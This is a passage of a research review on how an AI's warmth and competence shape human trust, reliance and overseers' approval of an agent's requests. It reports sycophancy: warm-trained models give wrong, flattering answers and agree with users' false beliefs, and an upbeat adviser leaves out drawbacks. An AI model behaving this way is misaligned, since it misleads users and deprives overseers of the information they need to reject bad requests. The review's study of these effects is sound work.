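| Human-likeness | No significant effect | +1.31 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did. Warmth mainly made the chatbot seem more human and more like the participant. Unlike in the Chinese survey, neither trait detectably changed the other's effect on trust.

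The four-to-one ratio depends partly on how far the instructions pushed each trait, and there is no common unit for comparing the two changes. A chatbot told to be minimally competent presumably gives poor or muddled answers, while one told to be minimally warm may just be curt. Most people would find the first fault much more serious.

Most of the effect also came from the lower half of each scale. Moving from minimal to medium competence raised trust by 1.97 points, but moving from medium to maximal added only 0.34. For warmth, the first step added 0.54 and the second almost nothing. Commercial chatbots are rarely as bad as the minimal versions, so the differences their users encounter probably affect trust much less than the overall figures suggest.

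"Warmth" in this experiment meant friendliness, since the instructions concerned tone, content and emotional expressiveness. Participants had no particular reason to suspect that a chatbot discussing biology was working against them. The results from the other 57 participants are consistent with a limited role for manner. Chatbots that showed they understood the user's state of mind gained about half a point of trust over those that showed the least understanding, but expressing shared feeling brought no gain. Understanding what a user needs helps a chatbot give a good answer, which sharing the user's feelings mostly doesn't do.

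### A trust game with an AI partner

People risk nothing by giving a rating. In their review of trust research, Li and colleagues recommend combining questionnaires with economic games, where researchers can infer trust from real decisions and people have less reason to give the answer that sounds best.

Samson and Zaleskiewicz used a standard game of this kind with 400 US residents. The participant and another player each start with 10 tokens. The participant can send any number of tokens to the other player, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The other player then decides how much to return. If the participant sends nothing, both players finish with 10 tokens. If the participant sends everything, the other player holds 40 and could split them equally, leaving both with 20, or keep them all. The participant gains by sending tokens only if the other player returns more than a third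 of the tripled amount.

Before deciding, participants read a short description of the other player. The researchers varied whether this player was a human or an AI agent, whether it was a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant or an "opponent" who wanted what was best for itself, and whether its skill in the game was 1 or 10 out of 10. Samson and Zaleskiewicz expected warmth to matter more for human players and competence to matter more for AI.

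| Description of the other player | Tokens sent to an AI | Tokens sent to a human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wants what is best for the participant | 6.32 | 6.31 |
| Wants what is best for itself | 3.47 | 4.85 |

Warmth affected trust in both humans and AI, but it mattered more for AI. People trusted a well-meaning AI exactly as much as a well-meaning human, but they gave a self-interested AI 2.85 fewer tokens than a well-meaning one, and a self-interested human only 1.46 fewer. Competence had a much smaller effect. Across humans and AI together, highly skilled players received 0.67 more tokens than unskilled ones (5.56 versus 4.89), while well-meaning players received 2.15 more than self-interested ones.

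Participants acted less on the difference in skill than on the difference in warmth, and weak wording about skill can't explain this gap. When they rated the other player on seven-point scales before playing, the descriptions moved their ratings of competence by 2.6 points and their ratings of warmth by 1.9.

The rules of the game explain this fairly well. The other player only decides how much to return, which takes generosity and hardly any skill. Being 10 out of 10 at the game may even mean being good at keeping the money. Samson and Zaleskiewicz found no sign that people sent less to a skilled opponent than to an unskilled one for that reason, but with about 50 participants for each combination of descriptions, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

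The stakes were tiny. Each token was worth a penny, so the gap between the well-meaning AI and the selfish one was less than three pence. People may be more careful with larger sums, or give more attention to skill when a mistake would be expensive.

A larger problem is that participants judged the AI by a label, without seeing it do anything. The researchers told them its intentions, an assurance that an overseer such as the storage agent's reviewer never gets. The label also mixed intention with relationship, since "partner" and "opponent" describe both.

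It is still worrying that a single sentence about the AI's goals, together with the word "partner", nearly doubled the amount people sent, and that any developer can add such a sentence to a product. The experiment can't show whether the extra trust was a mistake, because the right amount to send depends on what the other player would have returned.

### Why warmth leads in some studies and competence in others

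Trust was associated much more strongly with perceived competence than with warmth in the chatbot ratings, but the reverse was true in the money game. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Kadambi and colleagues varied how friendly the AI was and asked people to judge a source of information. Samson and Zaleskiewicz varied the AI's stated intentions and gave it control of people's money.

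A plausible explanation is that people give more weight to whichever judgement helps them more in predicting the outcome they face. Someone asking a chatbot about cell division assumes it is trying to answer but doesn't know whether it can, so competence matters most. Intentions matter most to someone sending tokens to another player, who is able to send some back but may choose not to. Friendliness is a poor guide to both ability and intentions, which would explain why it had only a small effect on trust in the chatbots.

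Wu and colleagues make a similar argument about language models. People usually value warmth in others because it benefits them, while another person's competence mainly benefits that person. But users assume that a language model has no self-interest, so its competence is available to them and helps them more directly than its warmth does. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 178 users, competence predicted the intention to keep using a model better than warmth did (standardised coefficients of 0.45 and 0.19).

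Warmth predicted liking better than competence did (0.41 against 0.27), but that result is less informative than it looks. To measure liking, respondents rated whether the model was "kind", "polite" and "approachable", which is close to rating its warmth again.

On this account, the money game reversed the order because people could no longer assume that the AI had no interests of its own. Two results that Samson and Zaleskiewicz cite from other researchers also fit. In the first, people solved a chess puzzle with teammates, who shared their goal, and trusted the highly competent ones more, whether human or AI. The second, a meta-analysis of experiments with robots, found that competence-related features had the greatest effect on trust, and in many such experiments the robot's purpose is probably not in doubt.

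#### The Coins game

The explanation was made to fit two experiments, so it needs testing on others. A good test would let people discover an AI's aims from its behaviour, with something at stake. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) reports three such studies, in which 501 participants played a game called Coins.

Two players move around a small room and collect coins, and each player is assigned one of the two coin colours. Under the original rules, a player earns one point for any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Each player therefore always gains by taking the nearest coin, but both do best if each takes only coins of their own colour.

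McKee and colleagues trained AI agents to play a game and varied them in two ways. Some agents played only for their own score, while others also played for their partner's. Some played steadily, while others made a random move half the time. Participants rated how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" each agent was. As the researchers intended, participants saw the agents that also played for their partner's score as warmer and the steady agents as more competent.

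In each of the first two studies, about 100 participants played against all four agents and said which they preferred. A one-step increase in an agent's relative warmth multiplied the odds of preferring it by 2.2 in one study and 2.6 in the other. Greater competence reduced the odds by about a fifth in both. Participants preferred the selfish agent that played badly to the one that played well, probably because a skilled selfish agent takes more of their coins.

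The third study measured a choice instead of stated preferences. After one round with a single agent, 301 participants decided whether to play the next round with it or alone. Warmth again roughly doubled the odds of staying with the agent, and competence had no detectable effect.

These results support the explanation and address some of the doubts about the money game, because the agents' intentions showed in their actions rather than in a label and the stakes were higher, with an average bonus of $7.43 in the first study. The results are also consistent with the idea that ability is a drawback in an opponent, which the money game failed to show.

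Two complications remain. Participants rated the agents after playing, so those who had scored well may have rated their partner more kindly. McKee and colleagues found that the ratings predicted preferences even after taking the score into account, so scores can't fully explain the link. People can also like a generous partner because it is easy to exploit, and choosing it for that reason is hardly trust. One participant described an agent as "almost too cautious in going after coins which worked for me".

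#### Choosing a system and watching a robot

Most participants in Gilad, Amir and Levontin's *The Effects of Warmth and Competence Perceptions on Users' Choice of an AI System* (2021) preferred a system high in warmth to one high in competence, according to Samson and Zaleskiewicz. This is consistent with the explanation, since choosing a system means accepting its aims for every later decision it makes. But people would make the same choice if they simply enjoyed pleasant software, so the result is only weak support.

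The robot videos of Christoforakos and colleagues are a harder test, because one study varied the robot's skill, another varied its intentions, and viewers answered the same two questions in both. Both studies showed a shell game, in which somebody hides an object under one of three shells and mixes them up. In the competence study, with 155 viewers, the robot guessed the right shell either three times or once in four tries. In the warmth study, with 157 viewers, the robot advised a human player. The well-meaning version sympathised when the player lost, gave correct advice and cheered when the player won. The ill-meaning version belittled the player, gave misleading advice and cheered when it worked.

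Viewers then answered questions about their faith in the robot's decisions, such as whether it would give the best solution when they were unsure. They also rated its trustworthiness on words such as "honest" and "truthful".

| Average rating | Low skill | High skill | Bad intentions | Good intentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faith in the robot's decisions (out of 7) | 2.10 | 3.03 | 2.90 | 3.40 |
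| Trustworthiness (out of 5) | 2.70 | 3.23 | 2.22 | 3.37 |

The robot's skill had the larger effect on viewers' faith in its decisions, and its intentions had the larger effect on how trustworthy it seemed. The comparison is between two separate groups of viewers, and the change in intentions was more noticeable than the change in skill. But that can't explain why the larger effect differed between the two questions.

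So whether warmth or competence goes more closely with trust can depend on the question researchers ask, even when warmth means intentions in both cases. Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. Much of the disagreement between studies may come from treating these three as one. The chatbot experiment measured how people rated their trust, the money game measured behaviour, and the robot studies measured predictions about decisions and opinions of character.

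In the robot studies, viewers saw the ill-meaning robot mislead a player on purpose and enjoy the result, yet they had only half a point less faith in its decisions than in the well-meaning robot's. Their faith was low in every version. They may have taken the question to be about what the robot knew, since it seemed to know the right answer in both versions. This should concern anyone who relies on overseers to notice bad aims, because an overseer who thinks the same way could decide that an agent is dishonest and still expect its next answer to be good.

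The explanation still holds after these tests, but more loosely than the first two experiments suggested. Warmth is more closely tied to trust than competence is when warmth means intentions and the person is exposed to the AI's choices or is judging its character. Competence has the closer tie when people take the AI's aims for granted or are judging the quality of its answers. The near tie in the Chinese survey also fits, because allowing AI "to make all decisions" means depending on both its ability and its aims.

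No experiment described here varied friendliness and intentions separately in the same task, so the two may work differently from how this account assumes. The balance between warmth and competence may also change over time, and most of these studies lasted minutes. *Beyond responsiveness*, a paper on AI learning devices, cites work by Bai and colleagues in which the influence of warmth on users' opinions of human-like AI grew with continued use, while the influence of competence declined. If that also holds for agents at work, a reviewer's opinion of an agent might depend more on warmth after months of approvals than in the first week.

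### Assistive and autonomous AI

Curșeu and Radu (2026) propose in *Beyond the Machine* that the effect of warmth depends on how much an AI system does by itself. They distinguish assistive AI that supports a person's decision, such as chatbots and recommendation tools, from autonomous AI that makes the decision itself, such as self-driving cars and programs that make hiring decisions. They suggest that human-like cues, including signs of warmth, help people accept assistive AI but can backfire for autonomous AI, where people may take warmth for fake empathy and see competence as a threat to their own position.

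Their paper is theoretical and does not test the idea. Evidence from games and ratings supports part of it. People tend to see an assistant as working with them, whereas an autonomous system may have a goal of its own, and intentions mattered most in that situation. A friendly manner does little to settle doubts about intentions and could easily look like salesmanship.

But the money game is evidence against a general rule that warmth backfires for autonomous AI. The AI player decided on its own how much to return, and a statement of good intentions still raised trust in it to the level for humans. If warmth does backfire, it should be when people don't believe the friendliness, and a credible sign of good intentions should still help.

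The distinction is also hard to apply to the agents that people now supervise. The storage agent works autonomously between permission prompts and becomes an assistant when it asks for approval. If Curșeu and Radu are right, its courtesy might make the reviewer more suspicious as the agent gets more freedom, and the reviewer might then reject sound requests. An experiment could test this by keeping an agent's friendly messages the same and varying only whether it must ask before acting.

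## Advice experiments: does an AI's manner change what people accept

Advice experiments show which of an AI's answers people accept, while ratings and money games show how much people trust the AI overall. Several of these advice experiments varied how friendly the AI acted, so they are evidence about friendliness rather than perceived intentions.

### Greetings in a trivia game

*REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of manner with almost everything else removed. Fifty people played a trivia game with two AI agents. For each question, such as what the capital of Estonia is, they saw only the opening words of the agent's reply, like "I'm certain it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the hidden answer or look it up later. Relying on a right answer won points, relying on a wrong one lost points, and looking it up left the score unchanged. Both agents used the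 same phrases, but one began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!".

On average, the greetings raised ratings of warmth by 33 per cent and competence by 8 per cent, but raised reliance by only 1.7 per cent. "I'm happy to help!" had the largest effects on warmth (49 per cent) and reliance (2.9 per cent). But warmer greetings didn't always produce more reliance. "I'm here to help" raised warmth by 26 per cent and barely raised reliance, while a plain offer of assistance raised warmth by half as much and reliance by 1.7 per cent.

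Zhou and colleagues also report a much larger gap in reliance, 30 per cent, between people who saw the agent as more competent and those who saw it as less so. This gap is only a correlation, because the researchers grouped participants by how their ratings of the two agents differed and then compared how often each group relied on the greeting agent. Someone who is inclined to rely on an agent may rate it as competent for the same reason, so the gap doesn't show that greetings could produce a 30 per cent change. Still, perceived competence accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in reliance, compared with 7 per cent for perceived warmth. That fits the earlier finding that competence is more closely tied to trust when people judge the quality of an answer.

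How confident an agent sounded affected reliance far more than how friendly it was. In another of their experiments, which used questions from five academic subjects, participants relied on the agent 83 to 90 per cent of the time when it expressed certainty and only 6 to 15 per cent of the time when it expressed doubt. Giving more weight to confidence makes sense because "I'm certain", unlike "I'm happy to help", is a claim about the answer. But that claim is only useful if the agent is right more often when it sounds certain.

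People also judged an agent's confidence against how it usually spoke. In a third experiment, participants met one agent that was often certain and another that was often doubtful. Both sometimes used moderate phrases such as "I think it's...". Participants relied on answers phrased this way 57 per cent of the time when they came from the doubtful agent and 52 per cent when they came from the certain one, even though they rated the doubtful agent as less competent (2.45 against 3.35 out of 5) and fewer wanted to work with it again (40 per cent against 74 per cent).

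The greeting experiment probably made participants more susceptible to friendliness than they would normally be, because they couldn't see the answers and had to go by the phrasing. Even so, the effect was small. However, participants' pay didn't depend on their score, and looking something up "later" took no effort, so they had little reason to think hard. Because the answers were hidden, the experiment also couldn't test discrimination, only whether a greeting made participants more or less willing to accept an answer they hadn't seen.

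### A warm chatbot with some wrong answers

*The Decision to Verify* could test how well participants discriminated between right and wrong answers, because the chatbot in its quiz got three of six factual questions wrong. Yazan and colleagues randomly gave each participant a warm or a neutral version of the chatbot. They rewrote the neutral answers to make the warm ones, keeping the facts the same. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional language, and closed with an offer to explore the topic further.

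The researchers chose questions that chatbots tend to get wrong because online sources conflict or a condition is easy to overlook. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer is a tigress that lived in Nepal and northern India, but the chatbot's answer was a mosquito. Participants chose from four options and could search the web with one click or use any other source.

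The table shows how the warm style changed the odds of each outcome, after allowing for participants' trust in chatbots, their confidence and several other factors. A value of 1 means no effect. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the style had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below .05.

| What participants did | Odds with the warm chatbot, relative to the neutral one | p-value |
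| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 2.05 | .030 |
| Agreed with a right answer | 1.93 | .057 |
| Agreed with the chatbot, all answers together | 1.60 | .077 |
| Chose the correct option when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | .347 |
| Chose the correct option, all questions together | 1.20 | .225 |

The warm style roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a wrong answer (log-odds estimate of 0.72). For example, someone who accepted half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about two-thirds of the warm chatbot's.

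The estimated effect was nearly the same for wrong answers (0.72) as for right answers (0.66), with p-values just below and just above .05 respectively. This is no evidence that the two effects differ, and Yazan and colleagues report no direct test of the difference. They nevertheless emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers. They suggest that people who found conflicting sources were unsure what to believe, and that the chatbot's warmth swayed them towards its answer without their noticing.

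A lower acceptance threshold explains this pattern better than a reduced ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The odds of agreement rose by about the same factor for both kinds of answer, whereas if warmth had reduced that ability, agreement with wrong answers should have risen more. The pattern is similar for the hypothetical reviewer with a constant d-prime of 1.12. The friendlier tone multiplied that reviewer's odds of accepting a right output by 2.05 and a wrong output by 1.71.

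This conclusion is tentative, because the estimates are imprecise. For wrong answers, the data are compatible with anything from a 10 per cent increase in the odds of acceptance to nearly a fourfold increase, and the range for right answers is similar but also includes no effect. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of discrimination. If warmth affects right and wrong answers equally, as the threshold explanation holds, the natural test is the analysis of all the answers together, which uses twice as much data. That analysis gave a smaller estimate and wasn't significant. The experiment is therefore decent but not strong evidence that a warm style makes people accept more.

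People agreed more with the warm chatbot's wrong answers but didn't detectably choose fewer correct ones. This may be partly because each question had three wrong options. A participant who rejected the mosquito could still choose another wrong animal, so some of the extra agreement may have come from people who would have been wrong anyway. Accuracy may also have fallen, but by too little for the experiment to detect.

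A lower threshold for approval isn't always harmful. Suppose the effect carries over to the storage agent, whose requests are right 98 times in 100, and a courteous tone doubles the reviewer's odds of approving any request. If the reviewer would otherwise approve 95 per cent of the right requests and half of the wrong ones, the tone leads them to approve about 24 more right requests and 3 more wrong ones of every 1,000 requests made. That is an improvement unless approving a wrong request is more than about seven times as bad as refusing a right one, which is probably not the case for renaming files but almost certainly is for deleting the only copies of financial records.

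### Who checks the answers

Checking could limit the damage from a low threshold if people checked the answers most likely to be wrong. The browsing records from *The Decision to Verify* suggest that they mostly didn't. Participants were no more likely to open a non-AI website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Only 54 of the 199 participants opened one for some questions but not others, while 82 opened one for all six questions and 63 never did.

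The warm style had no detectable effect on whether people checked. Their general trust in chatbots, which the researchers measured after the task, predicted checking much better. People with more trust were less likely to open an ordinary website and more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. General trust therefore also seems to influence the acceptance threshold.

Participants opened ordinary websites somewhat more often for questions they thought were hard for the chatbot. They were also much less likely to agree with its answers to those questions, but this scepticism was nearly as strong when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Participants rated the difficulty after choosing an answer, so some may have called a question hard because they had already rejected the chatbot's answer.

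Visiting more ordinary websites had no detectable link with accuracy. The researchers had picked topics on which websites disagree, so this result probably reflects the questions more than web searches in general. People who consulted other AI tools more than most were more accurate overall. But individuals were no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more than usual, so people who seek a second AI opinion may already be better at such questions.

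Under the rule for calibrated reliance, the 63 people who never opened an ordinary website may not have been careless. The researchers paid participants about £12.50 an hour plus 10p for each correct answer, so the bonus was worth about half a minute of their time, and a proper search could easily take longer. The same people might behave differently before approving a deletion. Because every question had the same reward, we can't tell from this experiment whether people check more when an error would be more serious.

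The sample may not be typical either. Participants had to install a browser extension that recorded the sites they visited, and most people who started the survey left after reading about the extension. Those who stayed knew that the researchers would see whether they had checked, which may have made some of them more diligent than usual.

Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when they explained how they had decided whether to trust it, and four of them saw it as a negative. One described the chatbot as "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". The small number of mentions is consistent with the researchers' view that warmth influences people without their noticing, but we would also expect it if warmth had little effect.

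### An assistant that argued against experts

Warmth had no detectable effect on decisions in *Personalized to Persuade*, the larger experiment by Yazan and colleagues about a fictional flood barrier. Participants could approve or reject a budget that experts wanted to set aside for risks. The AI assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, but it didn't tell anyone how to decide.

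The researchers varied two features of the assistant. The warm version used greetings, praise and emojis, and the tailored version explained its points with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The arguments were the same in every version.

| Version of the assistant | Switched to rejecting the budget, of those who first approved it | Average fall in confidence in the experts (out of 100) |
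| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral, not tailored | 41 of 68 (60%) | 11.5 points |
| Neutral, tailored | 39 of 72 (54%) | 4.4 points |
| Warm, not tailored | 42 of 73 (58%) | 4.0 points |
| Warm, tailored | 44 of 78 (56%) | 8.2 points |

Between 54 and 60 per cent of the people who had first sided with the experts changed their minds after talking to the assistant. With the tailored and untailored versions combined, the figure was 57 per cent for both the warm and the neutral assistant. Only 9.5 per cent of the people who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it, so people weren't changing their answers at random.

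The switching rate is striking, but it doesn't measure over-reliance because there was no correct answer. The assistant gave participants new arguments and the experts had no chance to reply, so it was reasonable to reconsider. The result also may not show that people defer to AI in particular, because a leaflet with the same arguments might have changed as many minds, and the experiment had no group that read one.

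When the assistant didn't tailor its explanations, warmth made it less convincing. The warm version reduced participants' confidence in the experts by about 8 points less than the neutral version did. When the assistant did tailor its explanations, warmth made no significant difference. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, or that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent on a serious subject, but they didn't test either possibility.

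People's decisions barely reflected these shifts in confidence. The warm, untailored assistant reduced confidence in the experts by only a third as much as the neutral, untailored one, yet almost as many people switched. A change of a few points in confidence may often be too small to reverse a yes-or-no choice. Warmth would have appeared to weaken an assistant's influence if researchers had measured only opinions, and to make no difference if they had measured only decisions.

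#### Trust in competence that is really about honesty

The experiment also measured two kinds of trust. "Competent trust" predicted whether participants rejected the budget, but "emotional trust", meaning how secure and comfortable they felt relying on the assistant, did not. This seems to be evidence that people act on an AI's perceived ability and ignore how it makes them feel.

But the questions on competent trust were about whether the assistant was honest, had integrity and gave unbiased information, not about its ability. In the terms of the older trust research, these are mostly matters of integrity, which is closer to perceived intentions than to competence. So the finding is that people who believed the assistant was honest with them were more likely to end up agreeing with it. This fits the money games, in which stated intentions strongly affected what people did.

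Even this link is uncertain. Participants answered the trust questions after making their final decision, so some may have called the assistant honest because they had just followed it. The two kinds of trust also overlapped heavily, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the estimates (0.21 for competent trust and 0.11 for emotional trust) are too close to show a real difference. Neither warmth nor tailoring had a detectable effect on either kind of trust.

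### Why only one experiment found an effect on decisions

The neutral assistants may already have been so friendly that greetings and emojis could add little. Participants rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 out of 7 in the quiz experiment and 4.49 in the flood-barrier experiment, both above the midpoint of 4. This may well have weakened the effects, since trust in Kadambi and colleagues' chatbots hardly rose beyond a medium level of warmth. But it can't explain why the two experiments differ, because the warm style raised warmth ratings by about the same amount in both (0.88 and 0.92 points).

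The tasks may explain it better. Participants in the quiz often had to choose between sources that contradicted each other, and they may have had little basis for choosing except which source seemed more trustworthy. The flood-barrier assistant gave three reasons for each point, so participants could judge the reasons themselves. If this explanation is right, a friendly manner should matter most when an overseer sees a request that comes without reasons and is hard to evaluate, such as a bare permission prompt.

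Yazan and colleagues point instead to the stakes. Their earlier work had suggested that warmth matters mainly when people are uncertain, and they argue that participants may not have minded being uncertain about a fictional flood barrier, since a bad choice wouldn't affect them. This may be part of the explanation, but the quiz participants had only 10p at stake, so the stakes differed little between the two experiments. Neither experiment shows what would happen if people stood to lose a lot. Serious consequences might make people ignore an AI's manner and look at the evidence, or might make them anxious and more grateful for a reassuring tone.

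The two results also may not conflict. Only the 291 people who first approved the budget could switch to the assistant's side. With a group of that size, the true difference between the warm and neutral assistants could be as large as 11 percentage points in either direction. The true difference would have had to be about 16 points for the researchers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The statistical power they report is for their analysis of confidence in the experts, not for these decisions.

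The flood-barrier results are compatible with warmth lowering the odds of acceptance by about 40 per cent, raising them by about 60 per cent, or anything in between. The quiz results for wrong answers are compatible with a rise of 10 per cent or more. Both results are therefore consistent with warmth raising the odds by about a third. An effect of that size would matter to a company whose staff approve thousands of requests, but both experiments were too small to measure it reliably. The doubling found in the quiz is probably an overestimate, because small experiments tend to reach significance only when chance has made an effect look larger than it is.

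### When a cheerful manner changes the advice

The experiments so far kept the content of the advice the same, which is good for isolating the effect of manner but may not be realistic. A developer who tells a model to be cheerful may also change what it chooses to mention. This seems to have happened in an experiment by Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*

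The researchers gave each participant an investor to play, such as a cautious one who wants a steady income. The participant described the investor's preferences to an AI adviser, discussed four companies with it, and ranked their shares. The researchers then compared this ranking with a financial expert's ranking for the same investor. In the personality part of the experiment, 31 people tried two advisers. The researchers had instructed one to be extroverted, agreeable and open, but not very conscientious, and the other to have the opposite traits.

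| Measure | Extroverted adviser | Conscientious adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match with the expert's ranking (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Willingness to use the adviser (out of 7) | 5.46 | 4.89 |
| Belief that it has good knowledge of the stock (out of 7) | 6.08 | 5.96 |

Participants were significantly more willing to use the extroverted adviser, although their rankings were worse after talking to it. They also reported more emotional trust in it, but the difference was significant only among people whose preferences both advisers had recorded reasonably well. They thought the two advisers were about equally knowledgeable.

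Takayanagi and colleagues looked at the conversations to find out why. The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to dwell on a company's strengths while overlooking serious drawbacks. The conscientious adviser was more balanced, but some participants found it less confident. Because the advisers differed in content and apparent confidence as well as friendliness, the experiment doesn't show that friendliness alone makes people accept bad advice. In the trivia game, confidence had a much larger effect than greetings did.

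The difference in rankings is also uncertain. Each ranking covered only four companies, so swapping two changes the score greatly, and the researchers report no significance test comparing the two advisers on this measure. The measure also doesn't show how often people followed the advice, since the advisers were meant to give information rather than recommend a purchase.

The problem it illustrates is still serious for oversight. If an instruction to be upbeat leads a model to leave out drawbacks, the overseer gets a more pleasant message with less of the information needed to reject it. This would reduce discrimination as well as lower the threshold, and an experiment that holds the content fixed could not detect the loss of discrimination. The storage agent's courteous message, for example, listed the dates and sizes of the backups but didn't mention what they contained.

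Participants also had trouble judging the quality of an adviser that had no assigned personality. In another part of the experiment, 29 people compared an adviser that used their preferences with one that didn't. Their rankings matched the expert's better with the first adviser (0.31 against 0.11), yet they rated the two about the same on nearly every question, including how well the adviser understood their needs. When the adviser got someone's preferences wrong, that person's ranking tended to run opposite to the expert's (−0.23). People who know little about a subject may be unable to spot bad advice about it, whether the adviser is warm or cold.

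### Advice labelled as coming from an AI

Knowing that advice comes from an AI may be enough to change what people accept. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, ran a game with real payments and found that this knowledge alone made people rely on the advice too much. They followed it even when it contradicted their own assessment and the other information they had. This often left them worse off and sometimes harmed other people.

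In *Overtrust in Algorithms*, an outline published before the results, the same researchers (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023) explain how they planned to test this. The game would be much like Samson and Zaleskiewicz's, except that players could send either all of their money or none, and their partner could return either half or nothing. In one round, some players would receive advice based on their partner's past decisions, labelled as coming from either an expert or an AI. Other players would get no advice, to show what most people do with the same information.

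Players would receive advice only once, so they would have no track record to judge it by. The researchers therefore planned to treat following advice against one's own intuition as a sign of too much trust. This is a reasonable measure of influence, but whether it also measures error is debatable, since advice that seems wrong can turn out to be right. The case for over-reliance is stronger because the study found that people often ended up worse off.

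A later student thesis, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), used a simplified online version of the game and found no significant difference between advice from ChatGPT and advice from another participant. Time pressure made no significant difference either. A null result from a simplified student study is weak evidence against the original finding, but it suggests that the label's effect may depend on details of the game.

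If the AI label does make people more accepting, experiments on warmth will miss that effect. Everyone in the trivia game, the quiz and the flood-barrier task knew they were dealing with an AI, so any trust the label produced was present in both the warm and the neutral groups. Comparing the two groups could show only what the greetings and emojis added.

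## Whether a warm manner is a sign of accuracy or good intentions

A warm style seems to make people somewhat more willing to accept an AI's answers. This extra reliance would be sensible if warm systems were right more often, or if they were more likely to work towards what the user wants.

A cue is informative only if it is more common in one group than in another. If 90 per cent of agents with good aims write courteously but only 45 per cent of agents with bad aims do, a courteous message doubles the odds that the agent's aims are good. If 90 per cent of each group write courteously, the message leaves those odds unchanged. The same reasoning applies to accuracy.

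### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) report the most direct test of accuracy in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o itself. The trained models used more empathetic phrases, informal wording and validation of the user's feelings. Their outputs scored higher on an automatic measure of warmth, and human raters also found them warmer.

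The researchers asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions from four tests, covering medicine, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and general knowledge. Another copy of GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human judgements.

| Test | Rise in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
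| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

After allowing for differences between tests and models, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. This is a large increase, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent across the tests. The paper's abstract and the University of Oxford's summary of the research, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want to hear*, both report a rise of 10 to 30 points. Those figures are well above the average and presumably describe the worst-affected models and conditions.

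Some of the wrong answers were very agreeable. Most models reject the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack, but the Oxford Internet Institute's project web page, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), quotes a warm model's reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

Ibrahim and colleagues also added a personal sentence to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

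When users stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" when asking for the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. It was already about 7 points higher when users stated no belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points come from an increase in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. This is still a problem for oversight because reviewers often reveal what they expect. If a reviewer asks the storage agent "These backups are all unused, aren't they?" and is wrong, warmth training makes the agent more likely to agree.

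Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations. People often soften or withhold unwelcome truths to protect a relationship, so a model that learns from human writing may learn warmth and evasion together. People who rate models' answers during training may also reward warmth over correctness. The experiment tests neither explanation.

### Warmth or retraining

Any retraining can damage a model, so the extra errors might not be due to warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

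In the most important check, the researchers retrained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with direct, concise and unemotional replies. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, which suggests that retraining alone did not cause the warm models' higher error rates.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that this comparison isn't enough. They rebuilt the set of ChatGPT conversations at a larger size (15,870 conversations) and added a neutral control by training models on the original replies with the tone unchanged. The table averages their results over the three factual question sets that both papers used (medicine, misconceptions and general knowledge).

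| Model | Change in accuracy after neutral training (points) | Change after warm training (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −9.0 | −5.3 |
| Average | −6.3 | −5.9 |

Neutral training did about as much harm as warm training. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was a mismatch between training on long casual conversations and testing on single factual questions.

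Comparing warm models with cold ones may overstate the harm from warmth. Direct, concise replies may by themselves improve a cold model's accuracy, as they seem to have done for Llama-70b, and this could hide some damage from retraining. A neutral control is a better comparison in this respect.

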